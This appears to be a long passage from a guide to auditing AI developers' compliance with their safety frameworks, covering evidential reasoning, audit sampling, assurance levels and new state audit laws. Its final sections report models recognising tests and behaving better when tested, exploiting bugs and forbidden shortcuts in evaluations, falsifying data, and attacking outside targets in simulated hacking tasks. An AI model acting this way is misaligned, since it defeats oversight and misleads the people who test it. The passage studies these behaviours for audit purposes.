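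Charts are most useful in large cases. Schum (2013) describes the methods he and the statistician Jay Kadane used on the large body of evidence in the Sacco and Vanzetti trial. Roberts and Aitken's *The Logic of Forensic Proof*, a guide for judges, lawyers and forensic scientists, covers the same kind of charting. Dawid (2008) describes formal tools that also start from a graph of the evidence. In the best known, the Bayesian network, the analyst attaches probabilities to the links and a computer does the arithmetic.

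### How people treat inference

Jurors react differently to an 80% chance that a defendant did something than to 80% reliable evidence that the defendant did it. The psychologist Gary Wells showed this in 1992 with mock jurors and a lawsuit over a bus accident. In one version, the defendant company ran 80% of the buses in the area. In another, a witness who was right 80% of the time identified the bus as the company's. Jurors thought the company was about equally likely to be responsible in both versions, but they were much less willing to hold it liable when the evidence was its share of the buses. Niedermeier, Kerr and Messé (1999) call this the Wells effect in *Jurors' Use of Naked Statistical Evidence*.

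At least one court has taken the same view. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), which Fischer recounts in *The Case for Sensitivity*, the defendant's bus schedule fitted the time and place of the accident. Massachusetts's highest court still upheld a ruling for the company because liability could not rest only on "mathematical chances". The philosopher Ross counts such cases as proof paradoxes because the evidence seems to meet the standard of proof, yet people hesitate to rely on it. *Statistical Evidence* (2022) argues that statistics alone should be enough for a civil ruling or even a criminal conviction.

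A common defense of the hesitation is that the traffic figures would have been the same whichever company's bus was involved, whereas a witness would probably have said something different if the bus had belonged to another company. Both can lead to 80%, but only the testimony is evidence about that particular bus. In the terms used here, the traffic figures give the starting odds and the testimony gives a likelihood ratio.

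Regulators could face the same problem with AI developers. Suppose records show that staff skipped a required test before 80 of 100 model updates, but not which 80. The probability that they skipped it before any given update is 80%, and a court might still refuse to find a violation for that update. It would be odd, though, to refuse to find that the developer broke its promise at all, since the records prove that staff skipped the test 80 times. The uncertainty matters only when someone has to prove a violation on a particular date.

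People avoid imposing liability on circumstantial evidence, even when it is more reliable than direct evidence. Researchers had offered three explanations: people think circumstantial evidence makes guilt less probable, they dislike its statistical character, and they find that direct evidence rules out rival accounts more easily. Zamir, Ritov and Teichman (2014) tested this reluctance in four experiments in *Seeing is Believing*. They controlled for all three explanations and the reluctance remained, so it is not confined to statistical evidence. They call it an anti-inference bias.

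A follow-up, *New Evidence About Circumstantial Evidence* (2016), reports that simple attempts to correct the bias did not remove it, and that the severity of the penalty did not seem to explain it. It concludes that the bias is mainly a conscious view about what is fair. If so, explaining the arithmetic to a jury may not help much, because a juror can accept that the log is more reliable than the witness and still think it wrong to punish a company without a witness.

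The usage log was better evidence than the release team member's testimony, but the experiments suggest that a jury might prefer her testimony. An investigator who plans to take an AI case to court therefore has good reason to look for someone who was there, even if the logs are strong. An auditor, who only needs to get the answer right, should guard against the same preference in their own judgment.

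### Courts that restrict inference on inference

Some American courts have a similar suspicion and bar juries from basing one inference on another. Applied strictly, this rule would stop a jury from concluding from the usage log that staff skipped the test, because the jury would first have to infer that the machines were idle. A milder version allows the second inference if the party has proved the first one to a higher standard. In civil cases, Florida's courts have required the first inference to exclude every other reasonable one.

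Wigmore objected that such a rule was unworkable because hardly any trial could go ahead under it. Even when an eyewitness testifies that the defendant was at the scene, the jury must infer from her testimony that he was there, and then infer from his presence that he committed the crime. Schum and Martin credit Wigmore as the first to point out that most inferential reasoning has this layered form.

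The formula supports Wigmore, because the quality of the links matters far more than their number. Three links in a row, each with a hit rate of 0.99 and a false-alarm rate of 0.001, reduce the original ratio of 9 only to 8.8. One link with rates of 0.8 and 0.1 reduces it to 4.3. A strict rule against stacking would reject both the three excellent links and the single mediocre one.

The milder version makes more sense, since a nearly certain first inference barely weakens the evidence. It is still too strict when a party has several chains. The engineer's summary and the accountant's summary would each be rejected if it had to exclude every other reasonable explanation, although together they raise the odds almost eightfold. The transitivity problem is a better reason for caution about long chains, because each extra link adds another point where a source with a stake might behave differently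 depending on what actually happened. A judge can deal with that by asking about the particular source.

### Whether to use numbers at all

All the figures in these examples are invented, and a real auditor would often have to invent them too. Tribe's *Trial by Mathematics* (1971) is the classic attack on using such numbers in court. He argued that people had greatly exaggerated the usefulness of mathematical methods at trial, and that even if the methods made trials more accurate, they would conflict too much with other values to justify their general use. As Lempert summarizes them, Tribe's worries included that the estimates would be imprecise, that things that are easy to count would crowd out things that are not, and that trials would be dehumanized.

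Taruffo, a legal scholar, objects that the calculation needs a starting probability, for which objective statistics are usually missing. Some writers would let the decision-maker supply a personal estimate instead, but Taruffo thinks that is unacceptable in court, where the judge must base the decision on objective evidence and reasoning that others can check.

Small errors in estimating low probabilities can also have large effects. In Lempert's assault example, a juror who believes that one in 10,000 non-assailants is a heroin addict, when the true figure is one in 1,000, will raise the odds of guilt twentyfold instead of twofold. The false-alarm rates of good logs are similarly small, and people have little feel for the difference between 1% and 0.1%. Dependence between logs is even harder to estimate, because two logs may share a fault that nobody has discovered.

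These objections are strong reasons not to tell a jury that the probability of a violation is 52%. Lempert accepted Tribe's case against giving juries such numbers, with narrow exceptions, but still used the mathematics as an aid to thinking about evidence. Schum and Martin likewise said no part of their study was meant to persuade courts to require numbers.

An auditor can go further than a jury by using ranges. Suppose the auditor knows only that the usage log's hit rate is between 0.6 and 0.95 and its false-alarm rate is between 0.02 and 0.3. If the log indicates that staff skipped the test, the probability that they did rises from 20% to somewhere between about 33% and 92%. The log is therefore evidence against the developer, but the auditor should not report a precise figure.

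Changing one input at a time is more informative. With the false-alarm rate fixed at 0.1, varying the hit rate across its range changes the answer only from 48% to 54%. With the hit rate fixed at 0.8, varying the false-alarm rate across its range changes the answer from 65% to 35%. The auditor should therefore spend the next day estimating the false-alarm rate more precisely.

The auditor can measure the false-alarm rate. Suppose other records prove that the machines were busy before 50 earlier releases, and the usage log never showed them idle. The false-alarm rate is then below about 6%, with 95% confidence, provided the log worked the same way this time. With a hit rate of 0.8, the log's ratio is at least 5.4. This does not answer Taruffo's point about the starting probability, but the auditor can repeat the calculation with starting probabilities of 5% and 50% to see whether the conclusion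 changes.

The same approach works when nobody knows whether two items are independent. If the engineer's summary and the accountant's summary share a hidden fault, the second might add nothing, which leaves the ratio at 2.8. If they are fully independent, the ratio is 7.8. The auditor's probability is therefore probably between 41% and 66%. If the auditor would make the same decision at either figure, the auditor can stop there. Otherwise, the next step is to find out whether the ledger and the log draw on the same data.

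## Gathering and grading evidence in an audit

An audit of whether a developer followed its safety framework covers a fixed period, often a year. The auditor decides which promises to check, collects records and testimony, tests them, judges how far to trust them, and writes a report for people who will never see the underlying evidence. Financial auditors have worked this way for decades, and most proposals for auditing AI developers borrow from them.

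### Setting the scope

Suppose an auditor is checking a year of conduct at the invented developer, which promised to run a cyberattack test before every release. The auditor first has to settle which dates and models the audit covers, and which version of the framework was in force on each date. If the audit covers only public releases, it cannot find a skipped test on a model that only staff used.

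Next, the auditor has to turn each promise into something checkable. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to do this. The simplest is to grade each promise as written. Outsiders can easily follow this method, but it leaves vague promises open to interpretation. A more demanding method is to break each promise into controls, which are specific procedures or technical measures that are either in place or not. In the paper's example, a developer has to maintain the accuracy of its safety case after release. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe. The controls include naming two staff members to watch over it, reviewing the threats every quarter, and holding a meeting after each release. The auditor then tests a random selection of controls.

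Controls suit most promises because an auditor can answer yes or no to whether each was met. But the company, or a firm it hires, would write them before the review, and it could meet every control in the example and still have a wrong safety case. A control's wording can also settle a dispute unnoticed. If OpenAI had written a control requiring misalignment safeguards only for High cyber models with long-range autonomy, an auditor testing it would have accepted OpenAI's side of the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute before starting. The auditor should therefore first compare the controls with the published promise. If the promise is too vague to test, Homewood and colleagues would let the reviewer report that compliance cannot be determined.

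Scope also affects how soon an audit goes out of date. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, discuss audits by a team that reports to the company's board instead of to the managers it examines. They divide these audits into three layers: the model's behavior, the technical systems around it (such as logging and access controls), and the company's governance (such as who can stop a release). They expect findings about models to go out of date fastest, because people keep inventing new attacks, and findings about governance to last longest. They also cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so about three would appear between annual audits.

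These are judgments, since nobody has measured how quickly the findings expire. They apply mainly to conclusions about the future. A finding that staff ran the cyberattack test on March 3 will still be true in December, but it is weak evidence of whether they will run the next one.

### Sufficient and appropriate evidence

The international standard ISA 500 and the US standard AS 1105 both require financial auditors to obtain "sufficient appropriate" evidence. AS 1105 comes from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Sufficiency is about quantity, and the auditor needs more evidence where the risk of error is greater. Appropriateness is about quality, which means relevance and reliability. For example, a complete and accurate list of who entered the building is reliable, but it is irrelevant to whether anyone ran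 a cyberattack test. An auditor cannot make up for unreliable evidence by collecting more of it.

Both standards also rank sources by reliability. Evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is generally better than evidence from inside it. Evidence that auditors obtain themselves is better than evidence they get through someone else, and an original document is better than a copy. Under the last two rules, evidence is better when there are fewer steps of inference between it and the fact it supports. The company's internal records are more reliable when it has good controls over how staff create and change them.

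These rules of thumb have exceptions. A cloud provider is independent of the developer, but it may know only that some machines were busy, not which test they were running. A provider's bill is also less reliable if the developer forwards it, because the developer could have altered it. Amendments to AS 1105 in 2024 address this problem by requiring auditors to evaluate the reliability of outside information that a company passes on electronically. A revision of ISA 500 proposed in 2022 would put more emphasis on qualities such as accuracy, completeness, authenticity and bias, which suit machine-written records better than the distinction between originals and copies.

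Homewood and colleagues sort a developer's information into four tiers. Structural sources, such as organization charts and board minutes, describe how the company intends to govern itself. Procedural sources include process documents and approval emails. Operational sources include staff interviews and observation of people at work. Technical sources include system logs and access to the models. The tiers are ordered from general to detailed, not by reliability. A log exported by the developer and a test run by the auditor are both technical sources, but the auditor has much more reason to trust the test.

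| Source | What it can show | Main weakness | How to strengthen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written policy | What the company told staff to do | Staff may not have done it | Get the version history, then look for records of the work |
| Signed statement by management | What managers are willing to assert | They have a stake in the answer | Ask for the records behind it |
| Staff interview | How people work in practice | Faulty memory, fear or coaching | Interview staff privately and compare their accounts with records |
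| Insider's report | A failure that no official record mentions | Partial knowledge or a grievance | Find the messages or files the insider describes |
| Log exported by the company | What the software recorded, and when | Someone may have filtered or edited it | Run the search on the original system |
| Test repeated by the auditor | What the test finds now | Staff may not have run it before release | Compare it with dated results from the time |

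Repeating a test provides the strongest evidence in the table for some questions and almost none for others. If the developer reported that its model solved 12 of 15 simulated attacks, an auditor who gets a similar result has good evidence that the developer reported its result honestly. But the invented developer promised to run its test before release, and staff could have run it a week late and got the same score. A dated log entry is better evidence of when the test was run than even a perfect repetition.

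The auditor must also check that the model on the test machine is the one customers received. An auditor can check the logs by following one release from start to finish with a release engineer to see whether the software records every test. If it does, a missing entry is evidence that a test was not run.

### What employees can tell an auditor

An employee may know about a failure that left no record, such as a manager's spoken instruction to skip a test. Homewood and colleagues cite research suggesting that employees sometimes tell reviewers about compliance problems they have not reported to senior management. They also list many reasons why employees may stay silent. Employees may fear retaliation or believe that speaking up will change nothing, and many would lose money if a release were delayed. Confidentiality agreements may also make them unsure what they are allowed to say.

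Interviews in which no one reports a problem are weak evidence of compliance. If ten engineers all say in front of a company lawyer that they know of no skipped tests, their answers are weaker evidence than ten independent denials, because the same fear of speaking openly could explain all of them. Private interviews, anonymous surveys and narrow questions help. "Who ran the test on the May release, and where did they save the results?" is harder to answer evasively than "Do you follow the framework?"

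An employee who does accuse the company may be wrong, or may have a personal dispute with it, like the dismissed engineer in the earlier example. The auditor can reduce these problems by using the accusation to find better evidence. If an insider says that a team used a particular chat channel on Tuesday to discuss skipping a test, the auditor can read the channel. The auditor can then base the conclusion on the messages, so the insider's motives matter much less.

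Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act will create another useful source of evidence. It requires large developers to give safety staff an anonymous internal channel for reporting dangers or violations. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and must usually share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter. An auditor who reads the reports can see what concerns staff raised before anyone knew which records the auditor would pick.

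However, the Act's protection against retaliation does not explicitly cover reports to an outside auditor. According to the text from the Illinois General Assembly, it covers reports to state and federal authorities, to a superior, or to certain colleagues with power to investigate. Other whistleblower laws might protect an employee who speaks to an auditor, but an engineer who fears retaliation may not want to rely on that possibility.

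### Sampling the records

A large developer may produce far more records than an auditor can read. Suppose the invented developer made 1,200 releases last year, counting every update. The auditor picks 59 at random from the whole year, so staff cannot pass by behaving well only in the month of the audit. For each of the 59, the auditor finds a cyberattack test dated before the release.

If staff had skipped the test for 5% of releases, each pick would have a 95% chance of being clean. The chance that all 59 were clean would be:

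0.95^59 ≈ 0.048

If p is the failure rate and n is the number of records checked, the chance of finding no failures is (1 − p)^n. When p is 5%, the smallest sample that brings this chance below 5% is 59 records. An auditor who checks 59 records and finds no failures can therefore report, with 95% confidence, that staff skipped the test for fewer than about 5% of releases. The confidence level means that if the rate were 5% or more, a sample of this size would contain no failures less than 5% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 5%.

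Five percent of 1,200 is 60, so the promise could still have been broken dozens of times despite this clean result. To bring the limit down to 1%, the auditor would need 299 clean records. If one of the 59 turned out to be a failure, the limit would rise to about 8%, but that single failure would already breach a framework that promises a test before every release.

Random samples are also poor at finding rare disasters. Suppose one of 40,000 logged accesses to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) was a theft. A random sample of 59 would have about a 0.15% chance of including it. Auditors would do better to search all 40,000 by computer for warning signs, such as a large download or an account belonging to someone who has left, and save random sampling for records that a person has to read.

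The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognizes every failure. If half of the skipped tests are falsely recorded as run, and the auditor accepts those entries, the 59 clean records support only the conclusion that the failure rate is below about 10%.

The most serious problem is that the sample provides no evidence about records the auditor could not have picked. Suppose the developer made 1,300 releases and left 100 of them, all untested, off the list. The true failure rate is 7.7%, but the auditor could check all 1,200 listed releases and find nothing wrong. Larger samples don't help, because the missing releases cannot be selected.

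Besides looking for test records for each release on the developer's list, the auditor has to test whether the list is complete. To do this, the auditor takes some other record of releases and checks whether each one is on the list. This record might be the cloud provider's usage records or, for public models, a history kept by outsiders. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) mentions a tool called stampr-AI that looks for changes in a model through its public interface. If the auditor picks 59 releases at random from such a source and finds all of them on the developer's list, the list probably omits fewer than about 5% of the releases that the source covers. A model that staff used only on the company's own machines could still be missing from both the list and the source.

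An honest auditor would include enough detail for the reader to see these limits, rather than state only that the developer complied. The auditor might write that they obtained a list of 1,200 releases from the developer, compared it with the cloud provider's records for public models only, chose 59 releases at random, and found a dated test result for each.

### Levels of assurance

Auditors outside finance often work under ISAE 3000, an international standard that distinguishes limited assurance from reasonable assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to give a positive opinion, for example that the developer complied with its framework in all material respects. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and reports only that nothing they found suggests otherwise. Hurried readers can confuse the two, but "we found no skipped tests" is weak evidence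 if the auditor read only the company's policies.

Brundage and colleagues propose a longer scale for AI developers. Miles Brundage works at AVERI, a research institute that promotes this kind of auditing, and several coauthors belong to organizations that could carry it out. Their four AI Assurance Levels differ mainly in how much the auditor can see and how much it has to trust the company. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

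| Level | Length and possible cost | Access | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on and off; its chain of thought (the reasoning text it writes before answering); a few internal documents; some interviews | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
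| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to the model's workings; samples of training and test logs; records of computing use and decisions; interviews across teams | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; skilled fraud |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models and training data; continuous monitoring; power to examine any process or decision | Deception that defeats the monitoring itself |
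| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Entirely new ways to evade checks |

They recommend level 1 as a baseline and level 2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they thought level 2 could be ready by mid-2026 and level 3 perhaps in early 2027, if companies and funders invested enough.

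The step from level 1 to level 2 is the important one for checking a framework. A level 1 auditor accepts most of the company's statements without checking them, so the invented developer could pass by showing a policy that requires the cyberattack test. A level 2 auditor would read the release checklists, interview the people who filled them in, and repeat some of the tests. A compliance audit needs findings like one of the paper's sample conclusions for level 2, that the auditor "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment".

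The scale is useful because it makes auditors disclose what they had to assume. But the lists of what each level can detect are expectations, and nobody has measured the actual detection rates. Nobody has shown, for example, that a level 2 audit catches the negligence and cherry-picked results it is supposed to catch. One way to test this would be for a developer to plant some false records, with the board's agreement, and count how many the auditor finds.

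### Reviews of real developers

Outsiders have reviewed parts of several developers' safety work, but Brundage and colleagues do not describe a complete compliance review of any developer. Homewood and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had committed to commissioning such reviews. In December of that year, Gomez and colleagues still saw little evidence that outside checks covered compliance with safety frameworks.

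METR has done some of the most thorough reviews. It reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might sabotage the company's work, including the report's methods, test results and descriptions of safeguards. In another review, it read the unredacted version of a safety document and could then tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable. For OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it used what the company privately told it about its plans to judge how capable later models might be. Outside reviewers also read drafts of the risk assessment for OpenAI's gpt-oss model and recommended changes.

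Each review gave the public more than the company's word, but none showed whether the company had kept every promise in its framework over a year. As far as Brundage and colleagues knew, the most access any of these outside evaluators had received consisted of model queries, chains of thought, versions of models without the usual refusals, a few internal documents, one staff interview, and private assurances from the company. An auditor with that access could find a dangerous capability but would struggle to tell whether the company had skipped a test.

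The evaluators also rarely had more than a few weeks and often had only days, and developers sometimes changed a model while outsiders were testing it. Brundage and colleagues also blame the promises themselves, many of which were too vague to verify.

Ordinary security audits are more established than AI safety audits. Anthropic is certified under ISO 27001, a general standard for information security, and some leading developers undergo similar audits. These audits do check company controls, but an auditor can certify that a company protects its customer data without looking at whether it tested a model for dangerous capabilities.

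### What Illinois and California will require

Illinois became the first state to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers when its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The requirement takes effect for each company on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after the company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later.

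The audit covers Section 10 of the Act, which requires a developer to follow its framework, publish a report with each new model and make no misleading statements about safety. It does not cover the duty in Section 15 to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. An auditor might still look at incident handling, because the framework must describe it, but could find a developer substantially compliant with Section 10 without checking whether it met the 72-hour deadline.

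The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of documents it has published. It may require the auditor to read them on site and take no copies. These limits protect trade secrets but make it harder to recheck the auditor's reasoning later. The access clause does not mention interviews, live systems or repeating tests. An auditor could argue that "materials" covers some of these, and should settle the point in the contract before starting.

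The auditor's report must judge compliance, describe the methods and the information reviewed, and assess the developer's internal controls. Once the report arrives, the developer has 30 days to make a summary and a redacted version public, and to give that version to the attorney general and the state emergency agency. Homewood and colleagues rank publishing a detailed report as the most open of their disclosure options, and Illinois requires something close to it. The state can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still redact trade secrets and security details.

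The Act does not specify a level of assurance. It refers to generally accepted auditing standards, so two auditors could both claim to follow the Act while one samples logs for months and the other mostly reads policies. The required methods section will be the best guide to how much weight a favorable report deserves.

A thorough audit may also cost as much as the fine for not having one. Brundage and colleagues put the cost of a level 2 audit at $1 million or more, and the maximum fine for a first failure to have an audit is $1 million. Fines for later failures can be higher, and few companies would want to explain publicly why they had skipped an audit. Companies may be more tempted to buy a cheap audit than to skip one, because the Act has no separate fine for hiring an auditor who did too little.

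California has started by regulating auditors. A state law, summarized in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires the state to set up a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct an audit covered by the law without registering. Registered auditors must avoid interests that could impair their independence, and must not seek or accept a job with a company while auditing it. The state can investigate complaints and remove auditors from the registry.

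A companion bill, SB 813, became law on the same day in September, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). It creates a voluntary system of "independent verification organizations" to assess AI models and takes effect on January 1, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill. An analyst quoted by MLex (2026) called the two laws a first step toward audit requirements.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

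The Illinois developer will choose and pay its auditor. The fee cannot depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other, but the developer can hire a different auditor the next year. Homewood and colleagues warn that auditors want to keep large clients and that small firms may feel this pressure most, because one developer could provide much of their income. AI evaluation groups have another reason to be cautious, because a developer they criticize may not give them early access to its next model.

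An auditor who depends on the client also has a stake in the answer, even if honest. A favorable report from that auditor therefore has a lower likelihood ratio, and a critical one deserves extra weight.

Auditors hired by developers have some reason to be rigorous, because they have reputations to protect. Developers also have a reason to hire respected firms, since they gain little from a certificate that nobody believes. But these incentives work best when outsiders eventually find out that an audit was wrong. If an auditor skips a test and no incident follows, its reputation may never suffer.

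Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers, a fund run by a regulator, or an industry levy could pay instead, and at level 3 they would forbid the developer from paying. They concede there is little evidence about which arrangement works best. Insurers have a reason to want accurate estimates of risk, but they may care less about a broken promise that is unlikely to lead to a claim, so their interests would not match those of a regulator enforcing a framework.

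An auditor needs expertise as well as independence. Homewood and colleagues rate the Big Four accounting firms highly for compliance work and handling secrets, but low for knowledge of frontier AI. Evaluation groups such as METR have the opposite strengths. A joint team could cover both, and the Illinois Act allows this by accepting auditors who contract with technical experts. But an evaluation group that already tests the developer's models for a fee would then be auditing a client, and perhaps checking its own earlier work. The developer could use different groups for testing and auditing, although Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI.

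Readers of the Illinois reports will be able to check some of this, because each report must name the people involved, disclose their conflicts of interest and carry the lead auditor's signature. If a developer replaces its auditor after a critical report, anyone who compares the two years' reports will see the change, but the Act does not require the developer to explain it.

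## What model tests and monitoring records can prove

A test report can support two claims. Suppose the invented developer's security team writes a dated report that it ran the cyberattack test on the final version of a model and that the model passed. The report is close to direct evidence that the team ran the test, but only circumstantial evidence that the model is safe to release, because a dangerous model can pass it.

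A developer that promised only to run a test keeps that promise by running it, even if the test is poor. If the developer promised to keep a risk low, whoever judges compliance has to work out how much passing the test reduces the probability that the model is dangerous.

### From a pass to a low risk

A pass is good evidence of low risk only if four things are true:

- The tasks represent the danger. A test made up of short puzzles may miss a model that is dangerous because it can work for days.
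- The testers drew out the model's full ability.
- The model behaved during the test as it would in use.
- The version that staff tested is the version that the developer released.

If any of these four assumptions is false, a dangerous model may pass the test. Suppose each is true 95% of the time, independently of the others, and the test catches a dangerous model only when all four are true. It then catches 0.95^4, or about 81%, of dangerous models.

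Call it 80%, and suppose the test passes a safe model 95% of the time. A dangerous model passes the other 20% of the time, so the likelihood ratio of a pass, in favor of safety, is:

0.95 / 0.20 = 4.75

An auditor who had put the chance that the model was dangerous at 20% would lower it to 5%. Now suppose the model recognizes the test and behaves better than usual, so that the test flags a dangerous model only 40% of the time. The ratio falls to:

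0.95 / 0.60 ≈ 1.6

The same pass now lowers the auditor's figure only from 20% to about 14%.

A flag keeps much more of its value as evidence than a pass does when the model recognizes the test. Its ratio in favor of danger falls from 16 (0.80 / 0.05) in the original example to 8. To make a pass more reassuring, the developer has to reduce the number of dangerous models that the test misses. A test that passed every safe model would raise the ratio for a pass only from 4.75 to 5, while one that caught 99% of dangerous models would raise it to 95. Repeating the test ten times adds little evidence if the model recognizes it every time.

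These rates are invented. Real ones are hard to measure because testers have no large collection of models known to be dangerous, but they can build substitutes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a model that Hua and colleagues trained to behave differently when it recognized a test. A developer could count how often its own test catches a model like that, though a model that developed this behavior by accident might be harder to catch.

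### Weak tasks and uncertain scores

Published tests of AI models, known as benchmarks, often measure something other than what their names suggest. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks with a team of 29 experts and found problems with the tasks and scoring that undermine the conclusions people draw from them. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026). The review covered benchmarks from academic conferences, so a developer's private tests may be better or worse.

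HELM Safety averages five benchmarks into one score, and *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) argues that such a score cannot support a claim about any one component. A good average is therefore weak evidence that a developer kept a promise about cyberattacks.

Even a well-chosen test can understate what a model can do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the model's scores as a lower bound, because better prompts or further training might bring out more ability. One test has 60 questions on the practical laboratory knowledge needed to create biological threats, with an expert baseline of 80%. Astra scored 63%, but it had refused to answer many questions. When OpenAI counted each refusal as a correct answer, the score was 90%. The true figure is probably somewhere between the two, and OpenAI cautiously treated the model as High for biological and chemical risk. A report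 that gave only the 63% would be accurate but would mislead readers about the danger.

Cheating can make a score even harder to interpret. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The model often exploited bugs in the test environment or used forbidden shortcuts, and METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts.

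| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given; beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. Its post is good evidence that an outside evaluator tested the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, but poor evidence of how long the model could work. If a framework had set a 24-hour limit without a scoring rule, the developer could have used the same data to claim that the model was under the limit as a critic could have used to claim that it was over.

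METR still concluded that the model did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so the conclusion was not fully independent of OpenAI. OpenAI also had to approve the post. METR understood this as a check for confidential material and did not change its conclusions, but it acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on private information. Favorable conclusions deserve a little less weight when the developer has this power.

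Even an up-to-date test version can differ from the released one. METR also had a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual guardrails, which is suitable for testing the model's maximum ability but not how well the released safeguards work. Published results can change too. OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark 19 days after release because staff had misconfigured the test. An investigator should therefore get the raw results and the original report as well as the current web page.

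### Models that recognize a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and the newest model from each of the three closed-source developers did better than its predecessors. Because the models were asked to identify tests, these results do not show that they notice tests unprompted or act differently when they do.

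In September 2025, OpenAI and the AI evaluation group Apollo Research compared models' behavior before and after training meant to stop them from scheming, or secretly working against their instructions. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that reasoning about being tested made the models take fewer covert actions. Some of the training's apparent benefit may therefore have come from models noticing the tests.

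Later findings are mixed. Heidari and colleagues cite one 2026 study in which stated awareness of being tested had little effect on the benchmark behavior of open models, and another in which it made the model Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests. In a third, models scored as safer after further training on documents about how tests are designed, though the models never mentioned a test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, argues that safety claims can mislead unless they specify the kind of awareness measured. An auditor should not assume that every aware model fakes good behavior, but cannot rule it out for a particular model without evidence about that model.

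When a model doesn't mention being tested, that is only weak evidence that it didn't recognize the test. Heidari and colleagues found signals inside six open models that distinguished tests from ordinary conversations, yet at least 93.9% of each model's outputs contained no sign of awareness. The internal signal barely predicted which outputs would mention a test. Rates of stated awareness also depend heavily on the grading instructions, so they mean little unless the report explains how the outputs were graded. Roughly 3% to 6% of outputs from the fine-tuned Olmo models showed some awareness when graded on a cautious four-point scale, but 57% to 67% of the same outputs did when graded on a 100-point scale.

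Apollo's tests of Astra show how a good result can be weakened when the model may recognize that it is being tested. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol, a rate about 200 times lower. Across Apollo's tests, however, Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at the highest. Apollo also had only three days with a near-final version. It concluded that the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction, which amounts to a likelihood ratio close to 1.

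Whether Apollo had enough time to test Astra is a separate compliance question, and an easier one. Kodama and Chen list what the European Code of Practice expects evaluators to have, including suitable access to the model, enough staff and computing power, and a recommended minimum of 20 business days for testing before release. Emails and access logs can show directly that Apollo had three days. That would give a regulator good reason to ask how much time Astra's other evaluators had, but it would not prove a breach, because the 20 days are a recommendation and Apollo was not the only evaluator.

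A bad result can also be weaker evidence if the model suspects it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated hacking challenges. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. It often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacks only when it correctly believes the targets are fake, the 60 attacks are weaker evidence of danger in real use. In the earlier example, if a safe model failed 20% of the time instead of 5%, the ratio for a flag would fall from 16 to 4. But the institute notes that models in earlier incidents had mistaken parts of a real environment for a simulation, so an investigator should not dismiss an attack because the model wrote that it was only a test.

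### Counting flags in monitoring records

Records of real use avoid some of these problems, because the model has less reason to think that someone is testing it. To approximate real use, OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with Astra and with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehavior 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had 53% fewer flags overall, and 57% fewer when OpenAI left out every case in which either model showed awareness. This is some evidence that stated awareness did not cause the improvement, but it doesn't rule out an effect from awareness that the models did not put into words.

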